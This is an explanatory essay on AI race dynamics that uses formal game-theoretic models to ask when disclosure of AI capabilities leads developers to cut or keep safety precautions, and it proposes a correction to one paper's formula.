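# When greater transparency about AI capabilities makes races more dangerous

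## What transparency means in a race, and why it is expected to calm one

Transparency in AI development means that people outside a developer (rival companies, governments, the public) can observe facts about its AI. These facts might be how well its models score on tests, how many chips it owns, when it expects its next advance, or how it checks a model before release. A race is a competition in which being first, or ahead, is worth much more than being second. Many people who worry about a race in AI, whether between companies or between the United States and China, want more transparency because they expect rivals who can see each other's progress to compete more calmly. There are good arguments for that expectation, but there are also exceptions. Researchers have studied these exceptions in formal models of technology races and in nuclear strategy, where an enemy may be able to destroy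 a weapon it can find.

Suppose two developers are each close to finishing a powerful system, with some weeks of safety testing left. If the first knew that the second was a year behind, it would probably run every test. If it knew that the gap was a few days, it might skip some. Without knowing the gap, it has to guess, and how much testing it skips depends on the guess. The same is true of the second developer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a formal model to study whether both would skip less if each could see the other's progress. They found two opposing effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win.

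The puzzle arises only because safety requires giving up some speed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) described two ways this can happen. Safety work can delay a system, since designing and testing a way to control it might take six months after the rest of it works. It can also reduce performance, as when a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept either, but in a close race, doing so may mean losing the lead to someone less careful. Scientists faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations. Commercial pressure can force the same choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*,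 Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned of a race to the bottom and called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up.

### The case for visibility

Rivals who cannot see each other's progress tend to plan for the worst. The American bomb project went ahead partly out of fear that Germany was close to building a bomb. Albert Einstein, quoted in Newsweek in 1947, said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. American planners in the late 1950s also feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. A developer that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety, and accurate information about the rival would correct the mistake.

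Political scientists have a more general argument that hidden strength causes conflict. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states that know war is costly fail to reach a settlement that avoids it. Suppose two players can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives the first player between $31 and $69. More generally, let the prize be 1, let *p* be the first player's chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two players' costs of war. Both then prefer peace at any split that gives the first player between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. But if each player is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

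Fearon argued that fully rational players can disagree in this way only if each knows something the other does not. If they pooled their information, they would reach the same estimate and again see the deals that both prefer to war. They don't simply share it because each also wants good terms. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it because disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack, so its rival discounts whatever it announces. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had private knowledge of its reformed army and, through a far better intelligence service, of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. It could not convince the Russians that they were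 overconfident, because they had no reason to believe its claims and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

This is a strong argument for some means of showing strength that a rival can believe, such as an inspector whom both sides trust. It does not follow that seeing clearly always prevents war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so that its outbreak in any one case remains partly a matter of chance. And Fearon himself identified a second route to war, which better information does not close. Suppose both sides agree that one of them will soon be much stronger. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its new power, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Let *p*₁ be its chance of winning a war now, *p*₂ its chance later, *c* the declining side's cost of war, and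 δ (between 0 and 1) the weight that both sides give to the next period. The declining side does better to attack at once whenever

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²,

roughly, whenever its expected decline is large compared with what war would cost it. Shared knowledge of the coming shift is part of the cause. An essay that applies both mechanisms to AI, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, gives more weight to this second one. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the bargaining picture fits such races in the first place, since the winner's gain may be too large and sudden for the two sides to haggle over shares.

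Agreements to slow down depend more directly on visibility. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous AI development, with verification as a key part of the plan because the parties do not trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine how much visibility can achieve without government enforcement. Their model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has two companies that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1. Safety, meaning the state of research and of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. Whenever the leading company's capability exceeds safety, both companies face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies can "pace" by each developing at speed *g*, and each can threaten to race at full speed if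 the other cheats.

Cheating takes time to discover, because companies build models in private before releasing them. If the lag before discovery is *L*, a company that races in secret gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. With a lag of six months and safety moving at half of top speed, the lead is three months of full-speed development, and the rival retaliates too late to take it away. Fudenberg and Koh prove that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing can hold only if the lag is no longer than some maximum, *L*\*.

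That maximum is sensitive to the hazard of disaster, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits at a rate α of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 20%, companies discount the future at 25% a year, and safety stays at half speed. If running ahead of safety carries a steady 10% yearly hazard of disaster, their formula puts *L*\* at about three years. With a 6% hazard, *L*\* drops to about six months, because a smaller head start is enough to tempt companies into a race they fear less.

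Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This is probably the best recent formal argument for visibility. It concerns rivals seeing the capability of each other's unreleased models, and the benefit comes from being able to retaliate quickly. Visibility makes a difference only when the risk is within a certain range. In the example, no amount of visibility sustains pacing if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 5% a year, and pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, or 15%. Both companies racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even prompt disclosure only makes restraint possible.

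The public and regulators also have a claim to know what AI developers are doing, since they cannot respond to what they do not know about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. It offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Bostrom argued that outside experts can also correct wishful thinking about safety, which has more room because developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether a system works and less about whether it is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Transparency does not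 restrain anyone by itself, though. In another essay Amodei, whose company had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, argued that the risks had grown enough that binding regulation must follow.

### What outsiders see, who they are, and how they learn it

These arguments concern different facts and different observers, and "transparency" covers all of them. Bostrom made a similar complaint about "openness", which he said has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. He expected openness about science and source code to make the final stages of a race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and the leader loses the margin it would need to pause. Early openness may do less harm, because the ideas would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. He thought openness about safety techniques was plainly good,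 as long as it did not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance, because a company that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

He had mixed views on openness about capabilities and expected progress. It helps society prepare and helps a government see when and where it would have to step in to keep control of the technology, but in some models it also makes the race worse. Unlike published code, which changes what a rival can build, a test score or a forecast changes what the rival believes about its position, and that may be enough to change how it acts.

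The term "capabilities" is too broad for some purposes. An observer might learn how strong a developer is in absolute terms, or only whether it is ahead. It might also learn where the developer's data centres are, what the developer plans to do next year, or how much effort it puts into safety. Someone who knows a competitor's rank can use it to decide whether to hurry, but would need to know where a data centre is to sabotage it.

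Who sees the information matters as much. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore saw much less than the evaluators did and had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

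Disclosures also vary in precision, and a vague one can reveal more than its sender intends. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it began helping defenders repair them. It shared the details of unrepaired flaws only privately, but every competitor now knew that such a model existed. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) analyses a warning that certifies a danger and discloses nothing else. A rival can infer progress even from that, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. Bostrom's hope that a developer might be open in one dimension while staying closed in the others therefore has limits.

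Finally, an observer may learn a fact because the developer volunteered it, because a law required its disclosure, or through spying. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a curve showing how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. He was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, whose chief scientist had proposed common limits based on such data. Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share these data. In Ding's model, developers with the most valuable leads stay silent more often, so a rival infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a mandatory one. With spying, the side being watched may not know what the other has learned. For example, Japan's view of Russian weakness in 1904 did not make Russia less confident.

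### Skipping safety, speeding up and attacking

Information about a rival can do harm in three ways. First, a developer that learns the race is close may skip safety work, releasing a system with less testing than it otherwise would have.

A company may also speed up without cutting any tests, by bringing forward a training run or moving engineers and chips to a new effort, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Ding reports that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Secrecy had not prevented this reaction, and fuller disclosure might have calmed it or made it stronger. Ding also says that public records cannot establish whether the Mythos announcement altered OpenAI's plans.

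A state that expects a rival's technology to shift the balance of power may try to destroy or sabotage it first. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this danger from the accidents that their model covers. A government planning such an attack would want to know where the machines are, how well their owner protects them and how soon they will matter. Test scores bear on the last of these, but a competitor deciding how much testing to skip would learn almost nothing from a data centre's location. A disclosure may therefore be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another, and the same fact may reassure a regulator and alarm a rival. Which facts about a developer's AI, shown to which observers, give them reason to slow down, and which give them reason to cut corners, hurry or strike?

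## A model in which knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) is an early formal argument that developers cut more corners when they know each other's strength. Later models of AI races have built on it. In its model, teams race to build the first powerful AI, and any team can get ahead by skimping on safety. The authors conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Their results are more mixed than that, since by the same formulas some races are safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

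### The rules of the race

The race has *n* teams. Each starts with a capability *x*, its strength before it takes any safety precautions. Capabilities are independent, and every value between 0 and μ is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and no other team finishes. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

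If the AI works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose to a rival. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with enmity 0.5 that loses to a rival with safety 0.8 has an expected payoff of (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4.

The size of μ determines how far recklessness can make up for a lack of skill. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that is rarely enough for a weak team to catch a strong one, but if μ is 0.1, it outweighs any difference in skill.

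Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, if each cuts its safety a little whenever the others do. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) look at what people actually do in a race. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases: no information, where no team knows any capability, including its own; private information, where each team knows only its own; and public information, where every team knows everyone's.

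### How much safety the teams keep

With no information, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team's AI is also more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety.

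With private information, a strong team can keep more safety than a weak one. Suppose each of two teams sets its safety to a fraction *k* of its capability, so that *s* = *kx*. A team of capability *x* then beats its rival with probability *x*/μ. If it lowers its safety by ε, it loses ε*x*/μ in expected payoff because of the extra danger in races it would have won anyway. But it also wins more often. Since its rival also gives up a fraction *k* of its capability, their scores are closer together than their capabilities, and the cut lets the team pass a rival with up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capability. This raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − *k*)μ), and each extra win is worth *es* = *ekx*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *ek*/(1 − *k*) = 1, or *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1.

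With public information, what matters is the gap Δ between the strongest team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To draw level, the runner-up must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

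The leader therefore keeps safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as *e*. In a race with *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, it chooses 0.4. The runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, as Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm, which is 0.2 here. The two teams then tie, and the leader wins because ties go to the stronger team. The runner-up could win by going slightly lower, but winning with safety of 0.2 is worth no more to it than losing to a leader with 0.4, since it values a rival's success at half its own. The leader does not add safety because the runner-up would then win.

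The overall risk of disaster is the winner's value of 1 − *s*, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk, small μ | Disaster risk, larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Only its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if μ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
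| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

### Two races with opposite results

Two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, both choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1 when they have no information, so there is no risk of disaster. With private information, the winner's safety is half its capability. The stronger of two teams has a capability of 4/3 on average, so average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, the winner's safety equals the gap between the teams' capabilities, up to 1. That averages 7/12, so making capabilities public raises the risk from 1/3 to 5/12, or from about 33% to 42%.

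Now let *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The teams mind losing less, but differences in capability are small compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. With no information, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. With private information, the winner's safety level is its capability divided by 1.5, which averages 0.22, so the risk is 78%. With public information, the winner's safety level is the capability gap between the teams divided by 0.5. The gap averages 1/6, so safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. Disclosing capabilities that were private therefore lowers the risk by 11 percentage points.

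Both enmity and spread differ between these races. The formulas give the following risks for every combination of the two:

| Enmity *e* | Spread μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Public information is safer than private only in the last row, where enmity and spread are both low. Lowering enmity makes a bigger difference when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, so reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles it. With private information and two teams, safety is capability divided by 1 + *e*, so the same change only reduces the divisor from 2 to 1.5. If enmity stays at 0.5, private information becomes safer once the spread, μ, exceeds 5/3.

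Private and public information are dangerous in different circumstances. With private information, each team knows only its own capability and takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. With public information, the winner is reckless when the top two teams are close, even if both are very strong. If the bitter rivals have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, the winner's safety is 0.95 with private information and 0.1 with public information. But if their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, private information gives safety of 0.6, while public information gives full safety because the weaker team can't catch up.

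Close races are also more common than races in which everyone is weak. Between the bitter rivals, the winner's safety falls below 0.1 in 1% of races with private information and in about 10% with public information. If μ doubles to 4, those figures drop to 0.25% and 5%. Armstrong and colleagues give the general rule that, as μ grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ with private information but only in proportion to 1/μ with public information.

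The difference between the public and private risks can be much larger with more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the private risk, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because it is less likely that all five are weak. But it raises the public risk from 12% to 27%, because the top two teams are usually closer when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share their knowledge of capabilities when enmity and spread are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement.

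### Not knowing one's own strength

The risk is never higher when teams have no information than in the other two cases. Between the bitter rivals, it rises from 0 to 33% when each team learns its own capability, and by another 8 percentage points when each learns its rival's, so most of the increase comes before anyone discloses anything. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it is weak enough for a desperate gamble to be worthwhile.

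Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this state as a lower bound on what competitors know, since in practice competitors probably have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. Today's leading developers also test their own models constantly.

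Developers already know their own test results, so a disclosure rule can only change whether rivals learn them, which moves a race between the private and public cases. The relevant comparison for policy is therefore 33% with 42%, or 78% with 67%, because disclosure rules can't bring about the zero risk of the no-information case. However, a developer may know its models' scores and still have little idea how far it is from the finish, which would put it somewhere between no information and private information. The model implies that an evaluation showing such a developer where it stood could make it more reckless, even if nobody else saw the result. But teams in the model already know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster, whereas a real developer may learn this from an evaluation.

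### The cliff between winning and losing

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and their own version, which allows for luck, gives different results. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post from 2018, identifies the same assumption as the main cause of corner-cutting. If two players divide equal budgets between capability and safety, and whoever spends more on capability wins, a player who is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by moving a little money from safety to capability. It gives up almost no safety by doing so, and its rival then has the same reason to move slightly more.

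The post replaces the cliff with a slope, so that extra effort raises the chance of winning gradually. A player should then move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in its chance of safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. Moving some staff away from safety work would raise its chance of winning to 44% and lower its chance of safety to 76%. The company would benefit from this only if a rival's victory would deprive it of more than about half of what its own victory is worth. It would nearly always benefit if such a small cut in safety decided whether it won.

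In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the cliff rewards risk-taking, so anything that smooths it, including ignorance of rivals' capabilities, should make the race safer. But he thought that real races mostly have no cliff, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that reaches the market second can still capture a lot of value. He therefore thought that it was probably not a problem for competitors to have a little more information about each other, though he cautioned that he used such simple models mainly for qualitative conclusions.

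This is a serious objection to applying the 2013 result to companies that share a market, though the model already allows for part of it, because a valuable second place is equivalent to low enmity. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, the gap in payoff between first and second place is half what it is at full enmity, and public information is still riskier than private, at 23% against 19%. At *e* = 0.1, however, public information is safer than private until μ passes about 4, by which point the risk is below 3% either way. The objection is weaker for states, if the first to succeed might gain a sudden and lasting military advantage.

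*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that laboratories could race even without the cliff. In Gan's model, their chances of winning a commercial prize change smoothly with their arrival dates. Each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger. In his main scenario, three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to capability research would stretch this to 69 months. The model is not evidence that real laboratories will race, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the modelled ones race at a speed he has assumed.

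Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In this ideal case, no laboratory could gain a lead, because its rivals would receive everything it discovered. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two teams with equal and public capabilities have a gap of zero and keep no safety at all, because each can still pull ahead by dropping precautions. Publishing only a test score would not prevent such a lead. Gan acknowledges that real releases also fall short of the ideal, because they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals.

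### Responses, agreements and attacks

Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what it sees, so, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, the model leaves out observation and coordination over time. In their own model, two companies keep advancing, at a shared risk of disaster, until each decides to stop for good. When that risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

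Here the companies observe a decision to stop, which may be more useful to a cautious rival than a measure of strength. Faster detection can still do harm when companies only partly trust each other to be rational. A company may then prefer to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of trust, improving detection can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, then restore it as detection becomes faster still.

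The teams in the 2013 model also cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, because the losers value some of what the winner gives away. If companies pledge a share τ of the prize, and consider that share going to good causes to be a fraction *d* as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies effective enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). With *e* = 1, a pledge of half the prize and *d* = 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625. A leader with a gap of 0.5 then keeps safety of 0.8, up from 0.5.

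Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to abandon such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities. Companies that already know them are often willing to accept a wider range of pledges than companies that don't. Public information may therefore be less harmful, or even useful, where companies can make such pledges. The companies would still have to trust the winner to pay, and a winner with enough power might be able to disrupt any attempt to make it pay.

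Teams in the model also cannot interfere with rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites two proposals for cooperation between the United States and China that would sustain restraint through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. In the 2013 model, a team that learns it is far behind stops chasing, so the leader can take its time over safety. If attacks are possible, a wide gap may no longer be safe, because a state that learned it was far behind might use that time to attack.

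## How luck and the size of the gap change the result

In research, a small lead rarely guarantees victory, and a weaker laboratory sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore changed Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which any lead is decisive, so that the weaker side can win by luck. They conclude that revealing capabilities raises the risk of disaster only when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and lowers it in other races. Their account of how competitors behave when they know each other's capabilities is sound. But their comparison with secrecy relies on a formula that appears to be mistaken, and correcting it reverses the result for the race they plotted.

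### Letting the weaker side win

The model keeps the capabilities, safety levels and enmity of the 2013 race but has only two competitors, which the paper describes as states. Each competitor's score, now called its performance, is still *k* = *x* − *s*. The first competitor wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 2, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the 2013 one.

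If full precautions would take six months, a lead of 0.1 is worth about 18 days.

Suppose both capabilities are public, and the stronger competitor wins with probability *p*. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *mp*(1 − *p*)ε, which is *m*ε/4 in an even race. (The paper labels this expression as the effect of a change in *m*, but it is the effect of a change in performance.) Each extra win is worth *s*₁ − (1 − *e*)*s*₂, the difference between winning with its own safety level and losing to a rival with the other. Against that, its technology is more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *p*ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

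*m*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − (1 − *e*)*s*₂) = 1,

and the same reasoning for the weaker competitor gives

*mp*(*s*₂ − (1 − *e*)*s*₁) = 1.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same work, derives these conditions in an appendix. They have no tidy solution in general, but they do when the competitors are equally strong. Then *p* is one half, and both competitors choose *s* = 2/(*em*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With *e* = 0.9, they choose full safety at *m* = 2, a safety level of 0.37 at *m* = 6, and 0.11 at *m* = 20.

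### Close rivals and distant rivals

Revealing capabilities makes distant rivals more careful and close rivals less careful. The table shows how much luck changes each effect when the two conditions are solved at *e* = 0.9. It gives the winner's average safety level, weighted by each side's chance of winning.

| Gap in capability | *m* = 6 | *m* = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0 |
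| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |

Safety rises with the size of the gap in every column. Luck increases safety most in the top rows, where a small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win. In the bottom rows, luck slightly reduces safety. At *m* = 6 and a gap of 1, the stronger competitor takes every precaution, but the weaker one keeps a safety level of only 0.3 and wins about 15% of the time.

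At a gap of 0.5, the race is more dangerous at *m* = 20 than with no luck. The weaker side keeps a safety level of about 0.1 and wins a tenth of the time, and the stronger side lowers its safety from 0.56 to 0.50 to guard against an upset. This is probably why risk does not rise steadily with decisiveness when capabilities are public. In the case the paper plots, with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the public risk is about 54% at *m* = 20 and falls back to 49% as luck disappears.

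The balance between the two effects depends on how often rivals are close. If μ is 1.44, about 13% of pairs have a gap below 0.1, and about 14% have a gap above 0.9, which is wide enough for full safety in a race without luck. Most pairs fall in between, where disclosure neither settles the race nor pushes rivals to take extreme risks.

### Comparing disclosure with secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, with luck included, the no-information case is still never riskier than the private one. They also find that risk rises with decisiveness in both cases, unless the risk is zero. Their main result compares public with private information. In the plotted case, public information is safer when *m* is below 6 and riskier when *m* is above 6. The draft's figures imply a risk of 36% with private information and 31% with public at *m* = 4, and 45% with private and 47% with public at *m* =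 7.

Their explanation is based on how much a small cut in safety changes a competitor's chance of winning. Competitors who know they are equally capable gain *m*/4 in their chance of winning for each unit of safety they give up, so halving *m* halves the incentive to cut safety, and both restore safety quickly. A competitor that knows only its own capability may well be far ahead or far behind, where a small cut changes its chance much less, so its incentives respond slowly as luck increases. If it is weak, it also never learns that it has no realistic chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks with safety.

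Two details of the comparison need correcting. The paper says that, with no luck, public information is riskier than private when μ exceeds ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*). The 2013 formulas give a square in place of the cube:

μ > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*), for μ of at least 1 + *e*.

At *e* = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1.64, so public information is riskier wherever the condition applies (μ of 1.9 and above). At the plotted μ of 1.44, which is outside that range, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.479% with public information and 49.474% with private information. In the no-luck limit, the information hazard (the harm done by spreading true information) is therefore only about 0.005 percentage points for the plotted race.

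The more serious problem is in the private case. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the safety level of a competitor with capability *x* as

*s*(*x*) = ∫ *F*(*c*)^*e* d*c* / *F*(*x*)^*e*, up to 1,

where the integral runs over all values up to *x*, and *F* is the distribution of capability with luck added to it. This would be right if luck were part of a competitor's capability and the competitor knew it before choosing its safety level. But in the game that the paper describes, luck comes afterwards.

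As μ approaches 0, both competitors have practically the same capability and both know it. There is then nothing left to reveal, so the no-information, private and public cases should all give the same safety level. With *e* = 1 and *m* = 4, the paper's no-information formula and its public conditions both give 0.5, but its private formula gives 0.35.

The correct condition resembles the public one. Let *q* be a competitor's chance of beating a particular possible rival, and *s*′ that rival's safety level. A competitor has no reason to change its own safety level *s* when

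the average of *mq*(1 − *q*)(*s* − (1 − *e*)*s*′) = the average of *q*,

with both averages taken over every rival it might face. Solving this numerically for the plotted race gives much lower private risks than the paper's formula does:

| Decisiveness *m* | No information | Private, paper's formula | Private, corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
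| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the corrected figures, public information is riskier than private by 8 or 9 percentage points at both values of *m*, and the order does not change at 6. At *m* = 2, the risk is about 2% with private information and 4% with public. Disclosure therefore does the most harm in this race when luck decides part of the outcome, and makes little difference when luck decides almost everything or nothing.

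As luck plays a larger part, safety recovers quickly between evenly matched rivals who can see each other's capabilities, as the paper argues, but it recovers even faster when they can't. With private information, a mid-range competitor with a capability of 0.72 keeps a safety level of 0.38 if there is no luck, about 0.50 at *m* = 7 and 0.68 at *m* = 4. If it knew it faced an equal, it would keep 0.32 at *m* = 7 and 0.56 at *m* = 4. Cutting safety helps most against a close rival, and a competitor that cannot see its rival's capability has to weigh that benefit against the races in which the cut would achieve little. Public information also leaves lopsided races in which the weaker side gambles and occasionally wins.

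Disclosure is safer than secrecy in some races, such as those without luck where enmity and the spread of capabilities are both 0.5. But luck reduces this advantage too. At *m* = 8, both risks are a little over 40%, and the risk under secrecy is if anything slightly lower. These are only a few points in a model with three adjustable quantities, and the published ranking may be right for some other combinations. Still, the paper's proof that the ranking depends on *m* in the way it describes is a numerical example that uses the mistaken formula.

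Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work that revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private in less decisive races. The corrected model doesn't support this as a general rule, but it does support their broader claim that luck makes races less dangerous, regardless of what each competitor knows. Even with capabilities public, the risk in the plotted race falls from 49% with no luck to 31% at *m* = 4 and 4% at *m* = 2. The information hazard remains, but in a race that depends heavily on luck, it adds to a small risk.

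### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the model so far, only the winner's technology can fail. In practice, a competitor that is behind may also run dangerous tests, before or after the leader succeeds. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety level and 1 − γ on the loser's. The original model has γ = 1, and at γ = 0.5 both count equally.

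With no information, this multiplies the safety level that each competitor would otherwise choose (before the cap at 1) by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*).

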